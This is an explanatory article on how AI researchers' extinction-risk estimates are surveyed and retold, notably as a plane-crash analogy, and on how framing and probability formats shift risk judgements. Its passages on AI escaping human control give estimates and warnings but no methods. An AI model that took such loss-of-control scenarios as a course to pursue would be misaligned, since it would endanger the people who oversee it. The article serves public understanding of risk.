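# How wording and vivid scenarios change the way AI extinction estimates feel, and whether they should change belief

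## The survey of AI researchers and its retelling as a plane flight

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers since 2016 how likely advanced AI is to end very badly for humanity. The typical answer has usually been 5% or 10%. Journalists and campaigners have retold these numbers as vivid scenes, the best known being a plane whose own engineers think it may crash. Most people seem to find the plane more alarming than the percentage. That raises a psychological question about how the change of wording affects people, and a separate question about whether it is evidence that should change anyone's mind about the danger.

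In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of respondents said there was at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, compared AI development to a plane flight in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times on 24 March 2023. They asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when "half the engineers who built it" say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it, and then asked, "Would you still board?" They wrote that over 700 top academics and researchers had answered the survey, and that half gave a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or something similar. They added that the technology companies "are caught in a race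 to put all of humanity on that plane".

A *credence* is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. An *extinction estimate*, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement or choice when the same facts are worded differently. *Vividness* is how concrete, specific and easy to picture a message is, and *affect* is the quick good or bad feeling that something evokes. A message can have either without the other, since a detailed description of a stapler is vivid but stirs no feeling, while the word "cancer" frightens people without giving them anything to picture. The *gut response* to a risk is how likely or frightening it feels, as opposed to the credence a person would state after thinking it over.

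By that definition, the plane comparison produces a pure framing effect only if it gives readers the same facts as the survey. It doesn't quite, and much of the argument about it since 2023 has been about the differences.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts ran the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random subset of the questions.

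The 48% comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and then split 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" through neutral to "extremely bad". For the worst outcome, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 14%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero. Katja Grace (2023), who leads the survey, warned in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the median means the respondent in the middle of the range gave a disaster a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect one. She considered the correct reading more worrying.

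"Extremely bad" is a loose phrase, and a respondent might have had something well short of extinction in mind. So AI Impacts added two more questions in 2022 and gave them to different random groups. The broader one asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The narrower one asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports 149 people in the first group and 162 in the second. The median answer was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

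These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts offered two explanations. The difference might be noise, since different people answered the two questions and their answers needn't match. Or it might come from the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, leaned towards noise because the middle of the group sits very close to the line between people who say 5% and people who say 10%. People like round numbers, and when few answers fall between 5% and 10%, a handful of respondents can double the median.

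The next survey supports her on the mechanics. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 replied. The survey repeated the questions and added a third version of the extinction question, limited to "within the next 100 years". This time 47% of those who answered the broader question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% for the narrower one. Because of that four-point difference, the median was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

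| Question | Year | People answering | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | under half |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | half |
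| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

It is harder to tell whether the remaining gap is only noise. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a difference of four points or more about one time in ten. But the narrower question has now received higher estimates twice, and naming a route to a disaster can make the disaster seem more likely, an effect close to what psychologists call unpacking.

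The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. "Between 38% and 51%" is therefore the accurate short form, and "half" is the upper end of that range. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

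Harari and colleagues did not say which of these questions the plane rests on, but it can be worked out from their wording and the survey results. Their bracketed phrase about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" comes from the extinction questions, which rules out the 48%. Of the two extinction questions asked in 2022, only the narrower had half its respondents at 10% or more. Sundin counted 81 of 162 in a May 2023 rebuttal, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Tristan Harris's own website gave the full claim at the time, including the "inability to control AI". The New York Times version omitted that cause and referred only to extinction "from future A.I. systems", as in the broader question. The sentence that accompanies the plane therefore combines the headcount of the whole survey, the result of the narrower question and nearly the wording of the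 broader one.

This is sloppy but less damaging than it looks, because the larger 2023 groups gave answers within a few points of each other, whichever of the two questions they got.

### What "48% say at least 10%" leaves open

Someone about to board wants to know how likely the plane is to crash. The share of engineers above a threshold doesn't answer that.

If 48 out of a hundred engineers say the chance of a crash is exactly 10% and the other 52 say zero, the average answer is 0.48 × 10%, or 4.8%. If the 48 are certain of a crash and the other 52 all say just under 10%, the average is 48% plus 5.2%, or about 53%. Both groups fit the headline. Adding the facts that a quarter said zero and that the median was 5% barely narrows the range, to between 4.9% and about 49%. Grace reported that 9% of respondents put the extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, a figure that retellings seldom include.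 Adding it narrows the range to between 8.5% and 30%.

The actual mean was 14%, and the people who answered 50% or more contributed at least 4.5 percentage points of it, about a third. A passenger who gives every engineer equal weight would use the mean, while one who distrusts extreme answers would use the median, 5%. These risks are quite different, though probably nobody would board at either, and the passenger can't tell from the comparison which one applies. It gives only a minimum for half the engineers and nothing for the rest, so a listener could assume that the others think the plane is fine or that nobody asked them.

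The researchers may themselves have been subject to a framing effect, before anyone retold their answers as a plane flight. In 2023 the mean probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%. The mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment, in answer to the broader direct question, was 16.2%, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also uses as its point of comparison. Extinction ought to fall inside "extremely bad", so the second number shouldn't be so much larger unless many respondents expect the disaster to arrive before high-level machine intelligence does, or without it. One plausible reason for the gap is that the five-outcome question makes people assign probability to good futures as well, while the direct question mentions only the catastrophe.

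Question wording certainly affected respondents' answers elsewhere in the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of outdoing humans at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When it asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, the answers implied 34. Respondents also put the full automation of all *occupations* about 70 years later than machines being able to do all *tasks*, though it is hard to see how machines could do every task without the automation of every occupation following soon.

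### What changes when the survey becomes a plane

The engineers in the comparison built the plane and have drawings and test results, so if half of them say 10%, it is natural to infer that they have found something wrong with it. The survey's respondents had published papers at two machine learning conferences, but nobody had built the systems they were judging. Sundin's version of this objection is that "there is no airplane" and no blueprint for one, and that asking AI researchers about superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. This was a fair point about the 2022 survey. It is weaker now, because AI systems have advanced a lot since May 2023 and some of the people now giving such estimates work on the most advanced ones. But a researcher's forecast is still different from an engineer's finding.

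People who hear the comparison also know that airliners almost never crash, and a good part of the horror of "10%" comes from that contrast. Advanced AI has no safety record, good or bad, so there is no normal rate to compare its 10% with. Listeners who react to the AI figure as they would to the plane are carrying over what they know about aviation. The figure itself could as easily be too low as too high.

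The plane analogy also differs from the real situation in who chooses the risk. Someone asked "Would you still board?" at the gate can go home. Harari and colleagues drop that choice within a paragraph, when they put all of humanity on the plane. In that version, a person who refuses to use AI is as exposed as one who uses it daily, and companies and governments make the decision. This arguably makes the real situation worse than the imagined one, since people generally resent a risk more when somebody else has chosen it for them. Either way, deciding whether to board is different from deciding on AI policy.

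The comparison also mentions no destination, so the flight seems to carry a risk and no benefit, and staying at home seems to lose nothing. In the 2022 survey, however, respondents gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 24% and an extremely bad one 14%, with medians of 10% and 5%. Harari and colleagues mentioned the benefits later in the essay, in one short passage about defeating cancer, finding drugs and solving the climate and energy crises. They answered that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That answer would be reasonable if collapse were certain, but it dismisses the benefits too quickly when collapse is only possible, because people regularly accept a serious risk of death for a sufficiently good reason, for instance when they agree to heart surgery.

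A flight is also over in hours, while the 2022 extinction questions had no time limit. The same respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving only by 2059. When AI Impacts added a limit of a hundred years in 2023, 41% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, compared with 47% without the limit.

A plane crash kills everyone on board, but the survey question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which may leave everyone alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 to answer critics of the surveys, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. She counts this among the survey's real weaknesses and warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand.

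A plane story that matched the survey would be clumsy. Several hundred people who research aircraft parts would be guessing about a plane that nobody has designed, that may fly somewhere wonderful in forty years, and that will have the whole world aboard regardless. About half of them would say there is at least a 10% chance that it crashes or that nobody can ever get off, and a quarter would say there is no chance of either. This version is still alarming, but it would have been too long for the first paragraph of a newspaper essay.

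### The objections to the survey, and the replies

The discussion so far has accepted the survey's results. Critics have challenged the survey too, and if they are right, the plane comparison has no basis.

Sundin's main charge was that the famous question had a response rate of 4%, because only 162 of the 4,271 people whom AI Impacts contacted answered it. This is a mistake, because AI Impacts showed the question only to a randomly chosen group, so the small number doesn't mean that people avoided it. In the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts has published the details, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page. A group of 162 does make the result imprecise, and "half" could easily have been anything from 42% to 58%. The larger group of 661 people in 2023 removed most of that imprecision.

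The people who never replied are a more serious problem. In the worst case, where everyone who didn't answer the five-outcome question in 2022 would have said less than 10%, the true share of worried researchers would be about 6% rather than 48%. Nobody believes that, but we can't rule it out from the survey's numbers alone, so we have to consider who was likely to reply and why.

AI Impacts has several responses to the concern that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take part. Its invitations described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and it paid participants, $50 each in the last round of 2022. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly limits how many of them could have been committed safety researchers. The most persuasive evidence comes from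 respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" and would have had no special motive to take part. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

By contrast, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard clearly did select itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer to almost the same question was 50.5% before the event began. If people with that outlook had answered the AI Impacts survey in large numbers, its median would hardly have stayed at 5%.

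People who refuse a survey because they object to its questions can also skew its results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from January 2024, quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his would push the results up. However, AI Impacts found that about 15% of the people who look at the first questions leave without answering any, and most of them probably leave before the page that mentions extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation, but only because she doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. On balance, the non-response objection looks weak against the median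 and somewhat stronger against the mean, which a modest surplus of very worried people could raise.

The same article pointed out that AI Impacts has had funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously. AI Impacts replied that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The stronger defence is probably that the questions are public, so anyone can check their wording for slant, as Dietterich did.

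More seriously, he also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" when they filled in a number, and nobody required them to justify it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. On this point AI Impacts largely agrees with the critics. In its FAQ, it calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace argues that they are still useful for two reasons. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if every number in it is a guess. Second, any policy on AI, including doing nothing, already depends on somebody's guess about the future, so it is better to publish the guesses of many informed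 people.

The first of these reasons is sound, and it limits how far the survey can support the plane comparison. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1% or 30%. Widespread concern is enough to make the plane scenario unsettling, but the scenario presents the risk as 10%.

Sundin thought the most unfair omission was the good outcomes. He pointed out that of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question, 50 put at least 50% on an extremely bad result and 110 put at least 50% on an extremely good one, so one could equally write that AI researchers see a good chance of paradise. Neither headline fits the 2023 results, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely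 bad one. Sundin's point is a good objection to the question "Would you still board?", because the answer depends on where the plane is going, but it is no reason to lower the 10% estimate, since the benefits of arriving don't affect the chance of a crash.

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The team also asked an open-ended question about what worried people most. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, and took this as a corrective to the talk of doom. It is a weaker corrective than Karanam suggests, because people's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction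 a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. AI Impacts also puts the survey's response rate at only 4%.

The mood among AI researchers has probably changed since then. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is only suggestive evidence that support for slowing down has grown.

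### The comparison comes back in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control.

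Other prominent researchers agreed with the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The warning reached a larger audience than earlier ones, but the numbers were not new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, had been saying 10% to 20% for some time, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

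Axios also used a plane comparison. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

This is a better comparison than the one from 2023. The speaker has inside knowledge, as Hubinger does. The dangerous aircraft is the *next* generation, which addresses Sundin's complaint that no plane exists, and Hubinger's estimate includes a date. Perhaps most important, the Boeing official gives a reason for the number, which is that the company does not know how to make the plane safe. A listener can ask whether that reason is true, but can't do the same with a bare percentage. However, one official has replaced half of a profession, and the comparison still leaves out the benefits of the trip and any explanation of why passengers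 on today's flight should be afraid of a future model.

Some critics thought the number should never have got as far as a comparison. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash, she pointed out, come from over a hundred years of aviation data, and extinction by AI has no equivalent, since it has never happened. There is no agreed method for producing the figure, and well-known people give anything from just over zero to more than 95%. She quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches more credible than anybody else's. Averaging many hunches doesn't help, in her view, because it only produces another one. (Her own retelling moved Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade"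 to 2030, which shows how easily these statements change as they travel.)

Shendruk is right that the percentage is not a measurement and that the plane comparison makes it look like one. The percentage is a credence, meaning how strongly a person believes something, and it should be judged by whether that person has good grounds for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody does. Hubinger and Christiano would answer that they do, because companies are trying to build systems that no one knows how to control. The lack of a record of past extinctions doesn't settle this disagreement, and it is no more a reason for a low number than for a high one.

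People inside and outside AI companies interpret "10%" differently. Inside an AI company, according to Axios, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as a safety alarm, because almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

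## How the format of a number changes judgement and feeling

The researchers surveyed answered in percentages, and Harari and colleagues kept that format when they wrote of a 10% chance of a plane crash, so the format can't explain why the plane is more alarming. Axios did change the format in 2026, when it turned Hubinger's estimate of over 10% into a one-in-ten chance. Experiments since the 1980s have found that such changes affect how large a risk feels and what people do about it. The format also affects which number people give when asked for an estimate, and this is probably the bigger problem for extinction estimates.

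### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A.

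Another 155 students read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths instead of lives saved. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is identical to A and D is identical to B. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals among university faculty and physicians.

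Their explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life adds less to the feeling than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain option wins. The same arithmetic favours the gamble when the outcomes are deaths, because a certain loss of 400 feels like 20 units of badness and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like 16.3.

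The result has held up, but with an effect roughly half the original size. In the *Many Labs* project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers also dispute whether the two wordings state the same facts. Mandel (2014) pointed out that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make Program A better than Program C. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corrin (2016) still found the effect after their own attempts to remove the ambiguity, so the ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

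The disease problem gave participants all the probabilities, so they didn't have to estimate any. The experiment is therefore evidence that wording changes what people choose, but it provides little evidence about what they believe.

The lung cancer treatment study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) is a closer match for the contrast between "10% chance of a crash" and "90% safe". In their figures, surgery killed 10 of every 100 patients during or soon after the operation. Radiation killed none at that stage but left fewer patients alive after five years. When the results were given as numbers of survivors, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. The wording affected doctors as much as patients. So reporting the AI survey as "half of researchers give humanity at most a 90% chance of avoiding this" would probably alarm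 people less than giving the chance of extinction, even though the arithmetic is the same. Similar wording would do little to reassure them about a plane, because people know that 90% is far too low for airline safety.

### Percentages against frequencies

Stating a risk as a count of cases instead of a percentage can also change decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, tested this on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose work includes deciding whether a patient is safe to release. The clinicians read about a patient and another expert's assessment of his risk. One group read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would probably commit an act of violence in the months after discharge, and 41% of them refused to discharge him. The other group read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, and 21% refused.

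The format alone roughly doubled the refusals, even though these were professionals making a familiar kind of decision. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "20%" describes one man who will probably hurt nobody, whereas "20 out of 100" makes the reader imagine twenty violent people.

A risk can seem greater when it is stated with larger numbers, even if its actual probability is lower. Yamagishi (1997) asked students in Japan to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They apparently reacted to the number of deaths and neglected the size of the group. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, or ratio bias.

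### "1 in 10" against "10 in 100"

In most direct comparisons, "10 in 100" sounds milder than "1 in 10", which is the opposite of what we would expect if large numerators frightened people. In seven experiments on pairs such as 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues found that people judged the same probability to be higher when the numerator was 1 (*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, 2011).

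Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, tried to replicate this effect five times and found no significant difference in three of the attempts. They then pooled their results with the original ones, giving 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The pooled effect was clearly real, at 0.42 standard deviations, but smaller than the first experiments had indicated. Five later experiments found an effect of only 0.18 standard deviations, though it still made people slightly more willing to cancel a trip abroad over a health risk. Pighin et al. (2023) note that the effect varies in size but has been seen in several languages and populations.

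*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) compares all the formats at once. In one of its experiments, a risk seemed smallest to people as a percentage. The same risk seemed 11 points higher as "x in 100", 13 points higher as "x in 1000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The gap may shrink for risks as small as 0.1%, but an extinction estimate of 10% is well within the range where the gap is large. By this ranking, the Axios version should sound more dangerous than Hubinger's own.

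Some evidence points the other way. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that people see frequencies with a small numerator, such as "1 in 20", as *less* risky. This follows from denominator neglect, and Yamagishi's result supports it, but neither figure in that result had a numerator of 1. Perhaps 1 is special because the reader can picture a single person, or picture being that person. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024), which found the "1 in X" bias outside medicine, offers roughly this explanation.

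### Who is most affected

Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, gave people a short test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, and then repeated several of the classic tasks. The less numerate half rated Mr. Jones as more dangerous when they read a frequency instead of a percentage, while the more numerate half rated him about the same in both formats.

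In another task, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 100 beans, 9 of them coloured, and the other held 10 beans with 1 coloured. The smaller bowl gave the better chance, 10% against 9%. A third of the less numerate people chose the larger bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

AI researchers are skilled with numbers, but that skill doesn't reliably remove these effects. Peters and colleagues also found a bias that was stronger in numerate people. They asked one group to rate a bet with a 7/36 chance of winning $9, and another group to rate the same bet with a 5-cent loss added for the other 29 outcomes. Numerate people rated the worse bet as more attractive, probably because $9 seems larger when compared with 5 cents than with nothing. Sirota and colleagues found that numeracy made no difference to the "1 in X" effect. The clinicians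 and doctors in the experiments above also showed these effects despite being reasonably numerate.

### The same public, asked twice about extinction

All of these effects are modest next to a result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) estimated threats to humanity and argued about them (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

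The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

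| Group and method | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. The first would justify almost any precaution, while the second would justify fairly little. Yet AI's median barely changed relative to the total, at 40% under one method and 50% under the other. People seem to have had a rough sense of how AI ranked among the dangers, but no stable estimate of its probability.

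The new method differed from the old one in at least two ways, the format and the examples, and people were also answering for a second time. To separate the effects of these changes, the institute would have needed two more groups, one that saw the examples but answered in percentages and one that answered in "1 in X" without examples.

There is some evidence that the examples mattered a great deal. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the lowest example probability and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger doesn't know how to interpret this. These people may have had no idea of the scale, or they may have chosen the bottom of the list to show that they thought the risk was tiny.

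The format alone may push answers down too. If "1 in 10" feels worse than "10%", a person with a fixed level of worry will need a smaller fraction to express it. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, yet saw more danger in a frequency than in the matching percentage. But a format effect of that size is far too small to account for a factor of 600,000. The range of probabilities in front of the respondents, whether it came from the examples or from their own associations with odds, very likely explains most of the difference.

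### Which of the two answers to believe

One could conclude that the percentages were inflated. Most people see percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, where a small chance is more like 5% than 0.0001%. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as an optimist about extinction by AI and then put the chance at around 15%. Errors near the bottom of the scale are also mostly overestimates. A person whose considered view is that the chance is one in a million can easily overestimate it at 1% but has almost no room to underestimate it, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes as an end-of-scale effect.

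The tiny answers are no easier to defend. Someone who sees only a one in a thousand chance that Hubinger is right about a 10% risk should still put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or more, which is at least 3,000 times the public's second median of 1 in 30 million. To give an answer that low, a person must be almost completely certain that every serious argument for the danger is wrong. Probably few of the 912 graduates had reasoned their way to that certainty after reading about lightning.

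So the survey mainly discredits estimates from untrained people, in either format. It is unclear whether it also discredits experts' estimates, because the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke in September 2024. One of its employees, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a weaker effect in both groups, because most of the experts had formed considered views before the tournament and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

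The tournament results give this a little support. Nearly all the AI experts gave estimates above about 1 in 1,000, perhaps because the percentage format discouraged lower answers, though they may have believed those numbers. The superforecasters also answered in percentages, but some still gave tiny probabilities, and their highest estimate for AI was about 100 billion times their lowest.

Slovic and Monahan, in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), found that the answer scale strongly affected how likely people thought a patient was to harm someone, and that it affected forensic clinicians in the same way as other participants. In 2000, Slovic and colleagues found that a scale with finer steps among the small probabilities again lowered clinicians' estimates, and that teaching clinicians how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. If the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts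 had filled in "1 in X" below a list of rare accidents, their median would probably have been lower than 5% or 10%, but nobody knows whether it would have been 4% or 0.01%.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed two ways to find out which method gives better answers: checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and measuring their accuracy in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true answer. They also suggested giving people a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking whether their own estimate is higher or lower. Karger later pointed out that researchers can also test accuracy with real causes of death whose rates are known, and asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez began below one in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure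 for lightning. The true value is about 1 in 50,000, so the example raised the estimate and made it more accurate, which shows that examples don't always lower estimates. By then, a larger experiment under Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) has since compared answer formats for quantities such as prices or temperatures, which is a different problem from estimating rare events.

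Even a method that worked perfectly for bee stings would not fully carry over to extinction by AI, which has no death rate to look up as stings do.

### When the choice of wording is itself information

In most of the experiments above, a change of response counts as a mistake because the facts were the same. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that it isn't necessarily a mistake, because speakers don't choose their wording at random and a sensible listener can learn something from the choice.

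In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but people use them in different circumstances, so listeners can infer something about what happened before from the description.

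The same reasoning can justify changing a belief in response to a frame. Suppose surgeons who consider an operation unusually dangerous mention its death rate 80% of the time, and other surgeons do so 40% of the time. If a patient thinks the two kinds of surgeon are equally common and then hears their surgeon mention the death rate, they should raise the probability that this surgeon considers the operation unusually dangerous from 50% to 67%.

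Words for probability carry even more implied meaning than numbers do. Teigen (2025) distinguishes how high a probability a phrase conveys from its "directionality", which is whether it draws attention to the event happening or not happening. "There is a chance" and "it is uncertain" may describe similar odds, but the first focuses on the event happening and the second on it not happening.

Information leakage probably explains part of the institute's result. A researcher who lists lightning deaths and future presidents before asking about extinction seems to be hinting at what a sensible answer would be, and respondents without firm views would reasonably take the hint. Asking for a percentage in a box also hints at a whole number.

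It applies much less to the plane comparison. Describing AI as a plane that may crash shows that Harari and colleagues find the survey result alarming. But they were writing to warn the public, and would presumably have chosen a frightening image whether the case for a 10% risk was strong or weak. If a speaker would use the same frame either way, hearing it should not change the listener's estimate. The reader also already has the number, and can infer little more from how the writers feel about it.

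The choice of a plane as the example conveys a standard of safety, which is relevant to whether a 10% risk is acceptable but not to whether the risk is 10%.

Readers could infer more from alarming language if it came from someone who usually avoids it. If an AI company's safety report switched from "likely safe" to "may kill", readers would learn something from the change, because they know the company had reasons to prefer the milder words.

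### The formats that researchers recommend

Specialists in risk communication agree on a few basic rules, one of which is to use numbers in addition to words. *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* (Okahata, 2025) reports that Ellen Peters and other experts think a phrase like "rarely risky" can mislead patients. Teigen shows how imprecise words can be with an example in which people completed one sentence about how much it was possible to win in a lottery, and then another about how much it was "almost impossible" to win. They tended to write the top prize of $1,000 both times.

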